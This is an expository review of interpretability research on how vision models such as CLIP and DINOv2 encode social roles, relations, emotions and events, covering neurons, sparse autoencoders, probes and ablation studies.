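# How vision models encode social roles and context in learned features

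## What roles, context and features are

A vision model is a neural network that turns an image into lists of numbers, which it or another program can use to name the contents, pick a caption or answer a question. Some of those numbers track objects and textures. Others appear to track social content, such as parenthood, an occupation or a kind of event, but what the model has detected is much harder to establish in these cases.

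In a photograph of an adult holding a small child in a clinic, the adult may be the child's parent or a nurse. A model can represent "adult", "child", "holding" and "medical equipment", which describe the picture well, without distinguishing between these two possibilities. To distinguish them, it must also represent the adult's role, the part a person plays in a scene or in society. That role depends on a relation, which is how two or more people or things are connected or arranged, such as "parent of", "facing", "holding" or "near". Parenthood is not directly visible in a photograph, so human viewers and models alike must infer it from other evidence.

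Much of that evidence lies in the adult's *appearance*, which includes age, face, posture and above all clothing, since scrubs would be nearly conclusive. The *setting* is the place and the objects around the adult. An examination table makes "nurse" likelier than a sofa would. *Co-occurrence* means that two people appear in the same image, whatever their arrangement. An adult and a child at opposite ends of a waiting room co-occur just as much as an adult with a child in her arms. A *relation* is how the two people are connected, such as whether the adult is holding the child or is its parent. *Context* is everything in the image outside the person or patch under study, so the adult's context includes the child as well as the room.

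In ordinary photographs, social roles usually appear with particular clothing, places and people. Nurses, for example, wear scrubs, work in clinics and stand near patients. A unit that responds only to scrubs will therefore look like a nurse detector on almost any collection of photographs. Showing that it detects scrubs rather than nurses would take an unusual image, such as a father in borrowed scrubs.

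### Relationship labels and the people who assign them

Researchers studying social relationships in photographs need a fixed list of categories. *Visual Social Relationship Recognition* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2018) uses six: friends, family, couple, professional, commercial and "no relation". Professional pairs know each other through work, like a coach and a player. In a commercial pair, one person pays the other for goods or a service, as a tourist pays a guide. The paper's dataset, People in Social Context, has 79,244 pairs of people in 23,311 images.

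The clinic photograph fits this scheme awkwardly. If the adult is a parent, the label is "family", but it would also be "family" for an older brother. If the adult is a nurse, "professional" and "commercial" are both defensible. The labels also have no direction. During training, Li and colleagues swapped the order of the two people and kept the label. This makes sense for a couple, but it means that "family" doesn't show which person is the parent. The dataset labels roles separately, as 66 occupations.

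In *A Domain Based Approach to Social Relation Recognition*, Sun, Schiele and Fritz (2017) used finer categories, with 16 relations such as mother-child and leader-subordinate grouped into five domains from social psychology. They also linked relations to roles. If two people are leader and subordinate, the leader has the role of boss, which lasts longer than the role of party guest.

Annotators sometimes disagree about the relationship between two people in an image. Li and colleagues had at least five people judge each image and treated a pair as consistent only when at least 60 percent of the annotators chose the same relationship. Among the consistent pairs, agreement ranged from 74.1 to 92.6 percent depending on the relationship. Sun and colleagues recruited five annotators from Asia, Africa, Europe and America, and all five gave the same answer for 42 percent of pairs. Annotators gave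 four plausible answers for one photograph of two men: friends, colleagues, leader and subordinate, and trainer and trainee.

Some of this disagreement among the annotators is information rather than error. When Li and colleagues trained their model on majority labels, its mean average precision (a ranking score out of 100) was 65.2. It was 68.3 when they instead trained on the spread of the annotators' answers, adjusted the loss to match and added the ambiguous pairs.

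The same experiments roughly show how much each kind of evidence helps, at least for the convolutional networks (an older type of image network) that Li and colleagues trained directly on the labels. A network given cropped pictures of the two people scored 54.9. Using only their positions and sizes in the frame gave 24.1, and adding these to the crops raised the score by two points. A network given other regions of the image scored 53.6, nearly as high as the crops. That score probably overstates how much the setting contributes, because those regions could overlap considerably with one of the two people. Combining the people with the context gave the 65.2. None of these variants isolates the relation, since a network can score higher by using features of the room without encoding who is whose parent.

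### Inside a vision transformer

Most of the models in this report are vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The network cuts the image into square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image contains 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called the patch token. The network adds a second learned vector to mark the patch's position. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token, which doesn't correspond to any patch, gathers information about the whole image, and a classifier uses its final state to predict a label.

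The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the Base size. Leaving out a rescaling step, each layer computes

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

where *h* stands for the tokens' vectors. Attn is attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel (12 per layer in the Base size), each with its own learned rule for which tokens to copy from and what to copy. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to what was already there, so a token's vector at any depth is its starting value plus everything that earlier layers have written to it. This running sum is the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a shared channel between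 the network's components.

In the clinic photograph, the token for a patch of the adult's sleeve initially contains only the patch's colours and a position. Any information it later contains about the child or the examination table comes through attention. The design also supplies very little geometry. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the position vectors carry no information about two-dimensional layout at the start of training, so the network has to learn all spatial relations between patches from data. Social relations such as "parent of" are not built in either.

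### Training with and without captions

CLIP, from OpenAI, learns to match images with their captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 query terms. They trained an image network and a text network together. Each training step takes a batch of N = 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way) between every image and every caption. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. CLIP therefore learns to pick the right caption for each image in the batch, and the right image for each caption, without having to write captions itself.

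DINOv2, from Meta, gets no text at all. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained it on 142 million images using two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The two receive different crops of the same image, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output for the class token. In a second task the student receives an image with some patches hidden and has to match the teacher's output at those patches, which the teacher can see. The loss in both cases is the cross-entropy

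$$-\sum p_t \log p_s$$

where $p_t$ and $p_s$ are the teacher's and the student's output distributions. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's past weights, so the training signal comes entirely from the images.

We can expect captions to teach roles because they can link images that look different. For example, nothing in DINOv2's objective rewards similar features for a nurse in scrubs and a nurse in a cardigan. But if people write "nurse" under both images, CLIP's image network can lower its loss by giving them some features in common. Radford and colleagues argue more generally that language can express, and therefore supervise, a much wider set of visual concepts than a fixed list of classes can.

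It is less clear how well this works for roles. Oquab and colleagues object that captions only approximate what an image contains, so training on them limits what the network retains. The matching task may also be easier than it sounds. CLIP has to pick out "A nurse comforts a toddler" from 32,767 other captions, but if nearly all of them are about something else, scrubs and a small child are enough to find the right one. CLIP would learn the finer distinction only from batches that contain a similar caption, such as one about a parent comforting a toddler in a hospital.

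Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, found content in CLIP that they could not match in DINOv2, including a feature for accidents in both photographs and cartoons. They hypothesize that captions explain the difference. But the two models also learned from different images, and Oquab and colleagues blurred identifiable faces in the web images they crawled for DINOv2. For anything to do with families or emotions, the blurring could matter as much as the lack of captions.

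### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A neuron is a single unit in a layer of the network. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Searching for a representation of "nurse" by inspecting each neuron's highest-activating images, the images in a dataset that make it respond most strongly, therefore often works poorly. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a neuron in an older image classifier that seems to respond to a mix of dog noses and metal poles. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) reports neurons that combine concepts as unrelated as ships and cars.

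One explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a network has more kinds of content to represent than it has neurons, so it stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explores this idea in small artificial networks. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, because neurons can be polysemantic even when there are enough of them to represent each kind of content separately.

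A feature is a unit, or a direction in a model's activations, that responds to one kind of content. A direction is a particular weighted mixture of neurons. Barez and colleagues define features more strictly, requiring them to both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect what the model does with it. Looking at images can support the claim that a feature predicts a concept, but not that it has a causal effect.

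A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, searches for such directions without a list of concepts to look for. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, define theirs, for an activation vector *x*, as

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

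$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The encoder, $W_{\text{enc}}$, gives every feature a score for this activation. TopK keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, $W_{\text{dec}}$, has one direction per feature. To reconstruct the activation, it multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction and adds the results to a learned offset, $b_{\text{pre}}$. The loss is the squared distance between the original activation and its reconstruction. Since only *k* features can contribute, the SAE must learn directions that recur across many activations to keep the loss low.

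A toy case with three dimensions, four features, *k* = 2 and no offset shows the arithmetic. Let the feature directions be (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and let the encoder score each by its dot product with the activation. For *x* = (3, 1, 2) the scores are 3, 2.2, 1 and 2. TopK keeps the 3 and the 2.2. The decoder returns

$$3\,(1, 0, 0) + 2.2\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3,\ 1.32,\ 1.76)$$

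and the loss is 0² + 0.32² + 0.24² = 0.16. The activation has become 3 units of the first feature plus 2.2 of the second.

The SAE does not name its features. Suppose a researcher looks at the highest-activating images and finds children in someone's arms for the first feature and clinics for the second. The SAE then represents the clinic photograph as child-in-arms plus clinic, and it may do so whether the adult is the mother or a nurse. Whatever distinguishes the two could be in the 0.16 that the SAE failed to reconstruct, or the model may not represent it at all, and a low loss does not show which is true.

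Real dictionaries are far larger. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained SAEs on patch tokens from the final layer of three CLIP models, with 32 times as many features as dimensions. A model with 768 dimensions therefore gets 24,576 features, of which about 30 are active on a typical token. They used BatchTopK, which fixes the total number of active features across a batch, so a complicated patch can use more than a plain one. Other SAEs, including those of Stevens and colleagues, limit the number of active features by adding a penalty on activation size to the loss. Gao and colleagues explain that this penalty also shrinks the activations that remain. Features can also stop firing, which wastes space in the dictionary. This happened to up to 90 percent of the features in Gao and colleagues' language-model SAEs when they took no steps to prevent it.

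### Probes, ablation and steering

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether they contain a given piece of information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's use on language models, where the target is typically a linguistic property. For images, the target might be whether a person is a parent or a nurse. Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its output with an average, to see what changes. Steering means raising or lowering a feature to see how the model's output changes. When Stevens and colleagues turned down a "blue feathers" feature, the predicted species changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker.

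An ablation can replace a whole internal vector or remove a single direction from it and leave the rest unchanged. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of how vision-language models (language models that receive images through a vision encoder) read diagrams, replaced the vectors at positions where probes did well with the average over all images and positions. As a control, it did the same at random positions, because damage anywhere might lower accuracy. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) reports that removing one direction from a vision transformer's activations raised the error in estimating depth by 165 percent, which is good evidence that the depth information is concentrated in that direction.

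Suppose a probe on the class token separates parents from nurses in clinic photographs with 95 percent accuracy. The probe may only be detecting scrubs, and even if the activations contain the role itself, the model may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) shows with language models and synthetic data that networks encode properties incidentally. Probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise irrelevant to the task. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested use more directly by deleting properties such as part of speech from the representations of the language model BERT and measuring the effect on word prediction. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much deleting that property affected prediction.

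Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same gap in a vision transformer they trained to count black squares and rectangles. They copied token activations from an image with one count into an image with another and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. In the final layers, probes could decode the count from the object tokens with over 90 percent accuracy, yet copying those tokens did not change the answer. Probes decoded the count poorly from the same tokens in the middle layers, but copying them there did change the answer. This was one small model tested on shapes in a grid, which are very different from images of people in a clinic. Still, the middle-layer result means that a weak probe result for "parent" would not prove that a model makes no use of parenthood.

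## Neurons in CLIP that respond to people, families and emotions

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) began the study of social content inside CLIP by describing single neurons that respond to celebrities, emotions, religions and parenthood. The paper calls these neurons multimodal because each responds to its subject in photographs, drawings and writing. The Spider-Man neuron, for example, responds to the hero in costume, to comic-book drawings of him and to a picture of the word "spider". The paper contrasts these neurons with a face neuron from an older image classifier, which barely responds to drawn faces or to text.

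The CLIP model that Goh and colleagues studied most closely, RN50-x4, has a convolutional image network rather than a vision transformer. The network is an enlarged version of the standard ResNet-50 design. Each neuron in the last convolutional layer is a filter that the network applies at every position of a coarse grid over the image. An attention step then pools the grid into the single vector that CLIP compares with captions. Goh and colleagues also looked at an experimental version that had learned to generate text instead of matching it to images. Its features seemed similar, which suggests that learning from captions matters more than the training task.

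### Methods for interpreting a neuron

To work out what a neuron responds to, Goh and colleagues looked at the images that activated it most. They also used feature visualization, which starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation until the picture is recognizable. The result tends to be a jumble if the neuron responds to both smiles and the word "joy", so they developed a variant that pushes the picture towards one theme, such as faces or text. Because CLIP recognizes text in images, they also rendered English words as images and recorded which ones activated the neuron most.

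These methods describe only a neuron's strongest responses. For a few neurons, Goh and colleagues therefore divided the full range of activations, negative and positive, into equal intervals and drew a fixed number of images from each. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing the activations. This gives an estimate of how likely an image is to belong to a category, given how strongly it activates the neuron. It doesn't show how many images in that category fail to activate the neuron, because most images of any kind have activations near zero, where a few samples represent a very large number of images.

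The extra labelling can change how a neuron is interpreted. One neuron responds most strongly to flags and country names from part of Africa, but at medium activations, which are much more common, the images mostly showed people of African descent. The highest-activating images alone would suggest a neuron for national symbols.

In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, Goh and colleagues judged 76 percent to be interpretable and 18 percent to be polysemantic, with parts that made sense separately. They could not explain the remaining 6 percent. The sample is small, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of interpretable neurons runs from 64 to 88 percent, and the researchers were grading their own interpretations.

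*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a stricter test of nine image networks, including a convolutional CLIP and a transformer CLIP. Crowd workers saw images that activate a unit strongly and weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. With real photographs as the examples, they were right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Synthetic visualizations helped less. Scores fell sharply when the two new images produced less extreme activations, so people who can recognize the images that activate a unit most strongly often can't predict how it responds to more ordinary ones.

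### Parents, gender and emotions

The neuron most directly relevant to roles is one for parental status, which responds to images of children, children's toys and children's drawings, and to words such as "mom", "dad" and "parent". Goh and colleagues describe it only briefly and did not label its images across activation levels, so it is unclear whether a father with his son would activate it more than a box of toys. In the clinic photograph of an adult holding a child, it would probably respond whether the adult is the mother or a nurse, because the child is there in both cases.

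Other neurons respond to pregnancy, age and gender. Goh and colleagues use "gender neuron" to mean one that responds both to people who present as a particular gender and to concepts associated with that gender. A neuron for women could therefore activate strongly on a picture with no woman in it, if the picture shows an object that captions often mention alongside women.

CLIP has dozens of emotion neurons, which respond not only to faces but also to body language, animals' expressions or settings. The surprise neuron responds even when most of the face is hidden, and it also responds to the text "OMG!". A "creative" neuron, which Goh and colleagues count among the emotion neurons, responds to art studios. The researchers warn that these neurons detect cues for an emotion, which the people in the image may not feel.

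English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, and Goh and colleagues argue that CLIP covers the rest by combining neurons. If we ignore where things are in the image, the match between an image and a text is approximately

$$\mathrm{logit} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T}\, W\, x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}} \rVert \, \lVert x_{\text{text}} \rVert}$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the activations of the image neurons, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the vector for the text and $W$ is a fixed matrix. For any given text, $W x_{\text{text}}$ provides one weight per image neuron. Goh and colleagues computed these weights for prompts such as "I am feeling jealous", repeated this for a long list of emotion words, and fitted a classifier that had to tell the emotions apart using few neurons. After some cleaning by hand, jealousy came out as a "success" neuron plus a "grumpy" neuron.

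This is a sensible way to find pictures that match the word "jealous", but it doesn't represent who succeeded and who is grumpy. Suppose both weights are 1, and a photograph of a prize-giving activates the success neuron at 3 and the grumpy neuron at 2. Before division by the vectors' lengths, the two neurons contribute 5 to the score whether the grumpy face belongs to the runner-up, who may well be jealous, or to the winner, who has no reason to be.

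Goh and colleagues tested the combinations by raising the activation of the top neuron in each on a blank image, and confirmed that the image then matched the emotion word more closely. This shows that the top neuron has a causal effect, but not that CLIP needs the whole combination. Some combinations also look like accidents of the training data, such as the one for "pressured", which includes a neuron for Asian culture.

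### The Donald Trump neuron

Donald Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They labelled about 650 images that activate this neuron to different degrees. Over 90 percent of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to him. Activations can be this extreme because their distribution has much thicker tails than a normal distribution. The neuron responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of Trump, and to his campaign slogans. It responds more weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

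To compare individuals, Goh and colleagues searched for photographs of public figures giving a speech at a microphone, which kept the setting roughly constant. The Trump neuron's responses matched an informal sense of how closely each person is associated with him. They describe the neuron as responding to a range of associations, most strongly to Trump himself. Pence's face may not account for all of the response to him, since the neuron also responds to slogans and a campaign sign in the background could activate it.

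In the master's thesis *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) retested the Trump neuron and nine others from the same layer of 2,560 neurons. All ten separated images of their subject from other images almost perfectly, which isn't surprising because Bocini had picked neurons with high selectivity. They differed much more on two other measures, both scored from 0 to 1. The first was how far CLIP's final image vector moved when Bocini switched the neuron off or doubled its activation. The second was how often people recognized the subject in images that strongly activated the neuron, including distorted and synthetic ones.

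| Neuron | Selectivity | Effect on CLIP's output | Human recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 1.000 | 0.279 | 0.613 |
| Raised hand | 0.999 | 0.177 | 0.840 |
| Fashion model | 1.000 | 0.310 | 0.440 |
| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 0.084 | 0.776 |
| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.198 | 0.204 |

The fashion-model neuron has the largest effect of the ten, but people recognized its subject less than half the time. A neuron can therefore look perfectly selective on a chosen set of images even when its label poorly describes what activates it.

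### Themes and roles

Goh and colleagues think of these neurons as a visual version of the topic features used in text analysis. A topic is a group of words that tend to appear in the same documents. A parenting topic might include "mom", "toy" and "bedtime", and a document could score highly on it without mentioning a particular parent. In a summary of the work, OpenAI similarly describes CLIP's highest layers as organizing images into "a loose semantic collection of ideas".

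This reading fits the parental neuron well. If the neuron responds to a toy, it tracks the theme of parenthood, which helps match images to captions because a photograph full of toys is more likely to have a caption about someone's daughter. But it need not identify which person is the parent. To do that, it would have to respond strongly to the mother and weakly to the child in her arms or the nurse beside her. Before pooling, the neuron has a separate activation at each grid position, so researchers could check whether it responds at the adult, the child or the toy. Goh and colleagues do not describe such a check.

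The difference between a theme and a role matters in practice. Goh and colleagues worry that CLIP could treat people as parents because of a child's drawing in the background. Written words can have an even larger effect. When the researchers overlaid the word "pizza" eight times on a photograph of a chihuahua, CLIP classified it as pizza with 83.7 percent confidence. They did not try this with roles, but a mug printed with "dad" might well activate the parental neuron.

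A single neuron may also contain narrower parts. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) studied a larger convolutional CLIP and split each neuron's contribution by the attention head that carries it to the output. One head carried the "butterfly clothing" part of a butterfly neuron. The parental neuron might divide similarly into parts for toys, drawings and children, although many of the parts they found were still polysemantic. Naming neurons automatically was also unreliable. For a neuron whose top images showed people, the best-matching words included "smileys", "masterpieces" and "affiliated".

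CLIP could still represent roles in some other way. Goh and colleagues note that CLIP represents most of the people it recognizes with several neurons together, not with a single neuron each. They also noticed that CLIP could often identify photographs from San Francisco, sometimes even the neighbourhood, but they never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspect that the information lies in a direction across many neurons, which is the kind of structure that sparse autoencoders search for. CLIP might represent "the adult on the left is the parent" in the same way.

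### Neurons in CLIP's vision transformers

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, extended feature visualization to vision transformers, including CLIP's. They adjusted the image to raise the sum of one unit's activations over all patches:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, l, i) = \sum_p (f_{l,i})_p$$

Here $(f_{l,i})_p$ is the activation of unit *i* in layer *l* at patch *p* of image *x*. A further term penalized noisy pixels. The method worked on the units inside the MLP but produced little of use on the vectors inside the attention step. In the Base size, each MLP has 3,072 such units, four times the length of a patch token. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that the extra units let the network represent different kinds of content separately.

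Ghiasi and colleagues found a unit for death or morbidity in layer 10 of a CLIP transformer. Its synthetic image resembled skulls and tombstones, and the photographs that activated it most included bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. The synthetic image for a music unit resembled a disco ball, and the unit responded to boomboxes, a record player and a performer. These things look very different from one another, so the units are unlikely to be responding to a shared shape or texture. Transformers trained only to classify images had units for single objects and common backgrounds instead. As with the Goh neurons, the evidence supports the view that these units respond to themes, but they did not label images across activation levels or test what the units do.

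One example from Ghiasi and colleagues shows why caution is needed with any feature that seems to be about people. The synthetic image for this unit shows a crowd, but its highest-activating photographs tend to show many copies of the same object, whatever the object is. Someone who had seen only the synthetic image could have called it a crowd neuron. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection built around object classes, so units for family life may also have been hard to spot.

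Other work on CLIP's transformers points to content closer to roles. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled neurons automatically and found that about a quarter of the labelled neurons in CLIP's late layers were named after activities, such as fishing and cooking. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) optimized whole images to match a prompt. The prompt "an interested person" produced someone with enlarged ears, a cue for listening. Similarly, Goh and colleagues' convolutional model combined a question-mark neuron and a heart neuron to represent "interested".

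Some neurons have less coherent themes than death or music. Gandelsman and colleagues, who found the neuron that mixes ships and cars, traced how each neuron affects CLIP's output through later attention heads. Each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2 percent of images. The text descriptions that best matched one neuron's effect included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a celebrity endorsement, which could suggest wealth, but the next described a Bullmastiff's neck folds. They also point out that many neurons encode the same concept, so removing one may change little because others compensate. An ablation could therefore miss the importance of a parenthood neuron, if a transformer had one.

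### Emotion neurons in recent vision-language models

Recent causal tests of emotion neurons examine the language half of vision-language models, not the image encoder. In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied three models that accept images and speech. For each of five categories (anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral), they picked the 0.5 percent of neurons most selective for it, then tested those neurons on separate photographs of faces.

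One of the models, Gemma-4-12B-it, recognized 60.5 percent of the expressions. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the neurons for one emotion, accuracy on that emotion fell to 34.7 percent on average, while accuracy on the others rose slightly to 63.0 percent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference. In the other two models, accuracy on the matching emotion fell by about 10 points. Neurons selected using speech also affected recognition of the same emotion in faces, so part of the representation is shared between voices and faces. All the images were of faces, so the study did not test whether these neurons also respond to body language or settings, as those in CLIP do.

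Which neurons are selected also depends heavily on the selection rule. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) compared four rules for selecting fear, happiness and sadness neurons in a vision-language model. Any two of the resulting sets shared at most 3 percent of their combined neurons. Combining the four rules gave more stable sets. Fear was the least stable of the three emotions, with 123 of its 256 selected neurons reappearing in at least 80 percent of resampled datasets.

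## Sparse autoencoder features for relations, events and cultures

In *Towards Multimodal Interpretability* (2024), Hugo Fry trained one of the first sparse autoencoders on a vision transformer, using the class token at a late layer of CLIP ViT-Large. The training images were from ImageNet-1k, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. On average, 26 features were active per image, and the autoencoder explained 86 percent of the variance in the activations, less than Fry wanted.

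Fry also looked at the transformer's MLP neurons, each of which seemed to mix three or four unrelated things. The SAE features were much easier to name. Some responded to France, to the First World War era or to Harry Potter, and three were named for relations: "mum and babies", "animals eating other animals" and "repeated identical animals or people".

The "Animals eating other animals" feature concerns only animals. "Repeated identical animals or people" includes people, but looking alike is not a social relation or role. "Mum and babies" is the closest match to the parent in the clinic photograph, but ImageNet-1k has very few classes for people, so most of the mothers are presumably animals too.

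Fry named all three features by looking at the 16 images that activated each one most. Sixteen pictures of ducks with ducklings would fit "mum and babies" and "one large animal among small ones" equally well, but a feature for the second would also fire on a duck beside another duck's young. Fry checked the names of a few other features with feature visualization, but not these three. The synthetic image for a tennis feature, for example, contained rackets, balls and the initials of the players' association. Fry also tried to name features through CLIP's text network, but the attempt failed after less than a day's work. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that top images may mislead when a feature does not depend on one spot in the image, which makes them a weak guide for this kind of content.

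A feature on the class token is also limited because it gives only one number for the whole image. For "animals eating other animals", that number can't indicate which animal is the predator and which is the prey, even if the feature detects the relation perfectly.

The named features are also a small selection. The vast majority of Fry's dictionary fired rarely and on seemingly random images.

### Countries and accidents

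Stevens and colleagues trained their SAEs on patch tokens, so a researcher can see where in the image a feature responds. They took 100 million activations from layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP transformer, using ImageNet-1k images, and did the same with DINOv2. Each dictionary had 24,576 features. A patch feature can also depend on other parts of the image, because attention has already brought in information from them. Ro and colleagues measure this dependence with a Contextual Dependency Score.

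Stevens and colleagues found features for individual countries in CLIP. Feature 7622 responds to symbols of the United States, including a portrait of George Washington, but not to a portrait of Louis XIV of France. Feature 13871 responds to the Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols but not to the Belgian flag, which has the same three colours as the German one. These negative examples are more informative than more images that activate the features strongly, because they make it unlikely that the first feature detects old portraits or that the second detects black, red and yellow. However, there are only a few of them, and Stevens and colleagues picked them by hand.

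The Washington example also shows how culture differs from role. Washington and Louis XIV were both heads of state, so a feature for that role should respond to both portraits. Feature 7622 separates them by nationality. It responds to Washington as an American symbol, much as it might respond to a flag.

The accident feature, 20652, fires on photographs of car accidents, crashed planes and cartoon crashes. DINOv2's dictionary had no single feature that covered the same range. Its nearest matches each picked up one visual aspect of an accident, such as crumpled metal in photographs. This is good evidence that CLIP has a direction for a kind of event, because a cartoon collision and a news photograph have few colours or textures in common. The examples are of vehicles, so they don't show whether the feature distinguishes between a driver, a victim and a paramedic at the same accident.

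It is also unclear how CLIP uses these features. Stevens and colleagues ran causal tests, but on objects and textures. Besides the "blue feathers" test, they reduced a "sand" feature in DINOv2. A classifier that labels each patch then changed its sand labels to earth or water and left the other patches mostly unchanged. The only evidence for the accident and country features is the images that activate them.

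### Whether captions make the difference

Stevens and colleagues credit captions for features like the one for accidents, but their two models had also learned from different images.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed this confound in *Data or Language Supervision*. They trained a CLIP model and a model of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, from scratch on the same 10 million images, with the same architecture and for the same number of passes through the data. Only CLIP received the captions. Simple classifiers trained on the two models' outputs were about equally accurate on ImageNet (65.8 percent for CLIP and 66.4 for DINO). CLIP was far better at telling car models apart (74.7 percent against 54.1) and also better on bird species (52.3 against 43.0), but DINO was two points better on flowers.

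Liu and colleagues then searched for pairs of images that one model treated as very similar (a cosine similarity above 0.8) and the other did not (below 0.5). The pairs that CLIP rated as similar tended to show the same type of object or the same written text in different styles. DINO's pairs shared colours and style. To measure this difference, they made images that each contained a single letter or digit. The average similarity between these images was 0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP, so CLIP separated different characters more clearly. A second test, on patterns such as grids and dots, was meant to show DINO's advantage, but the two averages were nearly equal (0.478 and 0.497).

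Captions change what a model groups together even when the images are the same, which makes the explanation by Stevens and colleagues more plausible. This result doesn't confirm the explanation for social content, because Liu and colleagues tested objects, text and patterns, and did not train SAEs or look for events, cultures or roles. Their dataset was also 40 times smaller than the original CLIP's. When they attached each image network to a language model to answer questions about images, CLIP was clearly better at reading text, scoring 47.5 percent against 40.0. On general questions, the two networks were level when paired with one language model, and CLIP was about four points ahead with another.

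Models trained without captions can also group things at a fairly abstract level. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained SAEs on DINOv2's class token and compared the features with the tree of categories from which ImageNet takes its classes. For each feature, they listed the classes that activate it and found the smallest category containing all of them. The score is

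$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{\text{number of classes that activate the feature}}{\text{number of classes in that category}}$$

A feature that fires on killer whales and grey whales has a coverage of 2/2 = 1, because those are the only two whale classes. If it also fired on submarines, the smallest shared category would be something like "physical object", which contains nearly all 1,000 classes, and the coverage would fall to about 0.003. In a late layer, Olson and colleagues found 90 features that perfectly covered a category of several classes, including whales, woodwind instruments and warships. Across all 40 layers, 479 of 491,520 SAE features had coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions.

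This is about one feature in a thousand, but it rules out the strong claim that abstraction needs captions. It is weaker evidence about events or roles. DINOv2 could group whales or woodwind instruments by appearance, but a crashed plane and a cartoon car wreck look much less alike, so they would be harder to group that way.

Another way to compare models is to train one shared dictionary on several of them and look for features that fire in only one. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the features specific to DINOv2 concern depth, perspective and geometry, such as corners and the top faces of boxes. Those specific to SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different training loss, respond to both an object and its printed name. This fits the idea that captions link images that look different. The examples again concern objects and spatial layout.

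### What a single dictionary can't settle

A missing SAE feature does not prove that the model lacks the information. Stevens and colleagues compared one dictionary from CLIP with one from DINOv2. They chose the sparsity penalty and learning rate by inspecting the resulting features. Another SAE trained on DINOv2 might have learned a feature for accidents.

The scale of this problem is considerable. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained the same SAE four times on the same data and changed only the random seed. To compare two dictionaries, they paired up the features so that the total similarity was as high as possible, then took the average:

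$$\mathrm{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

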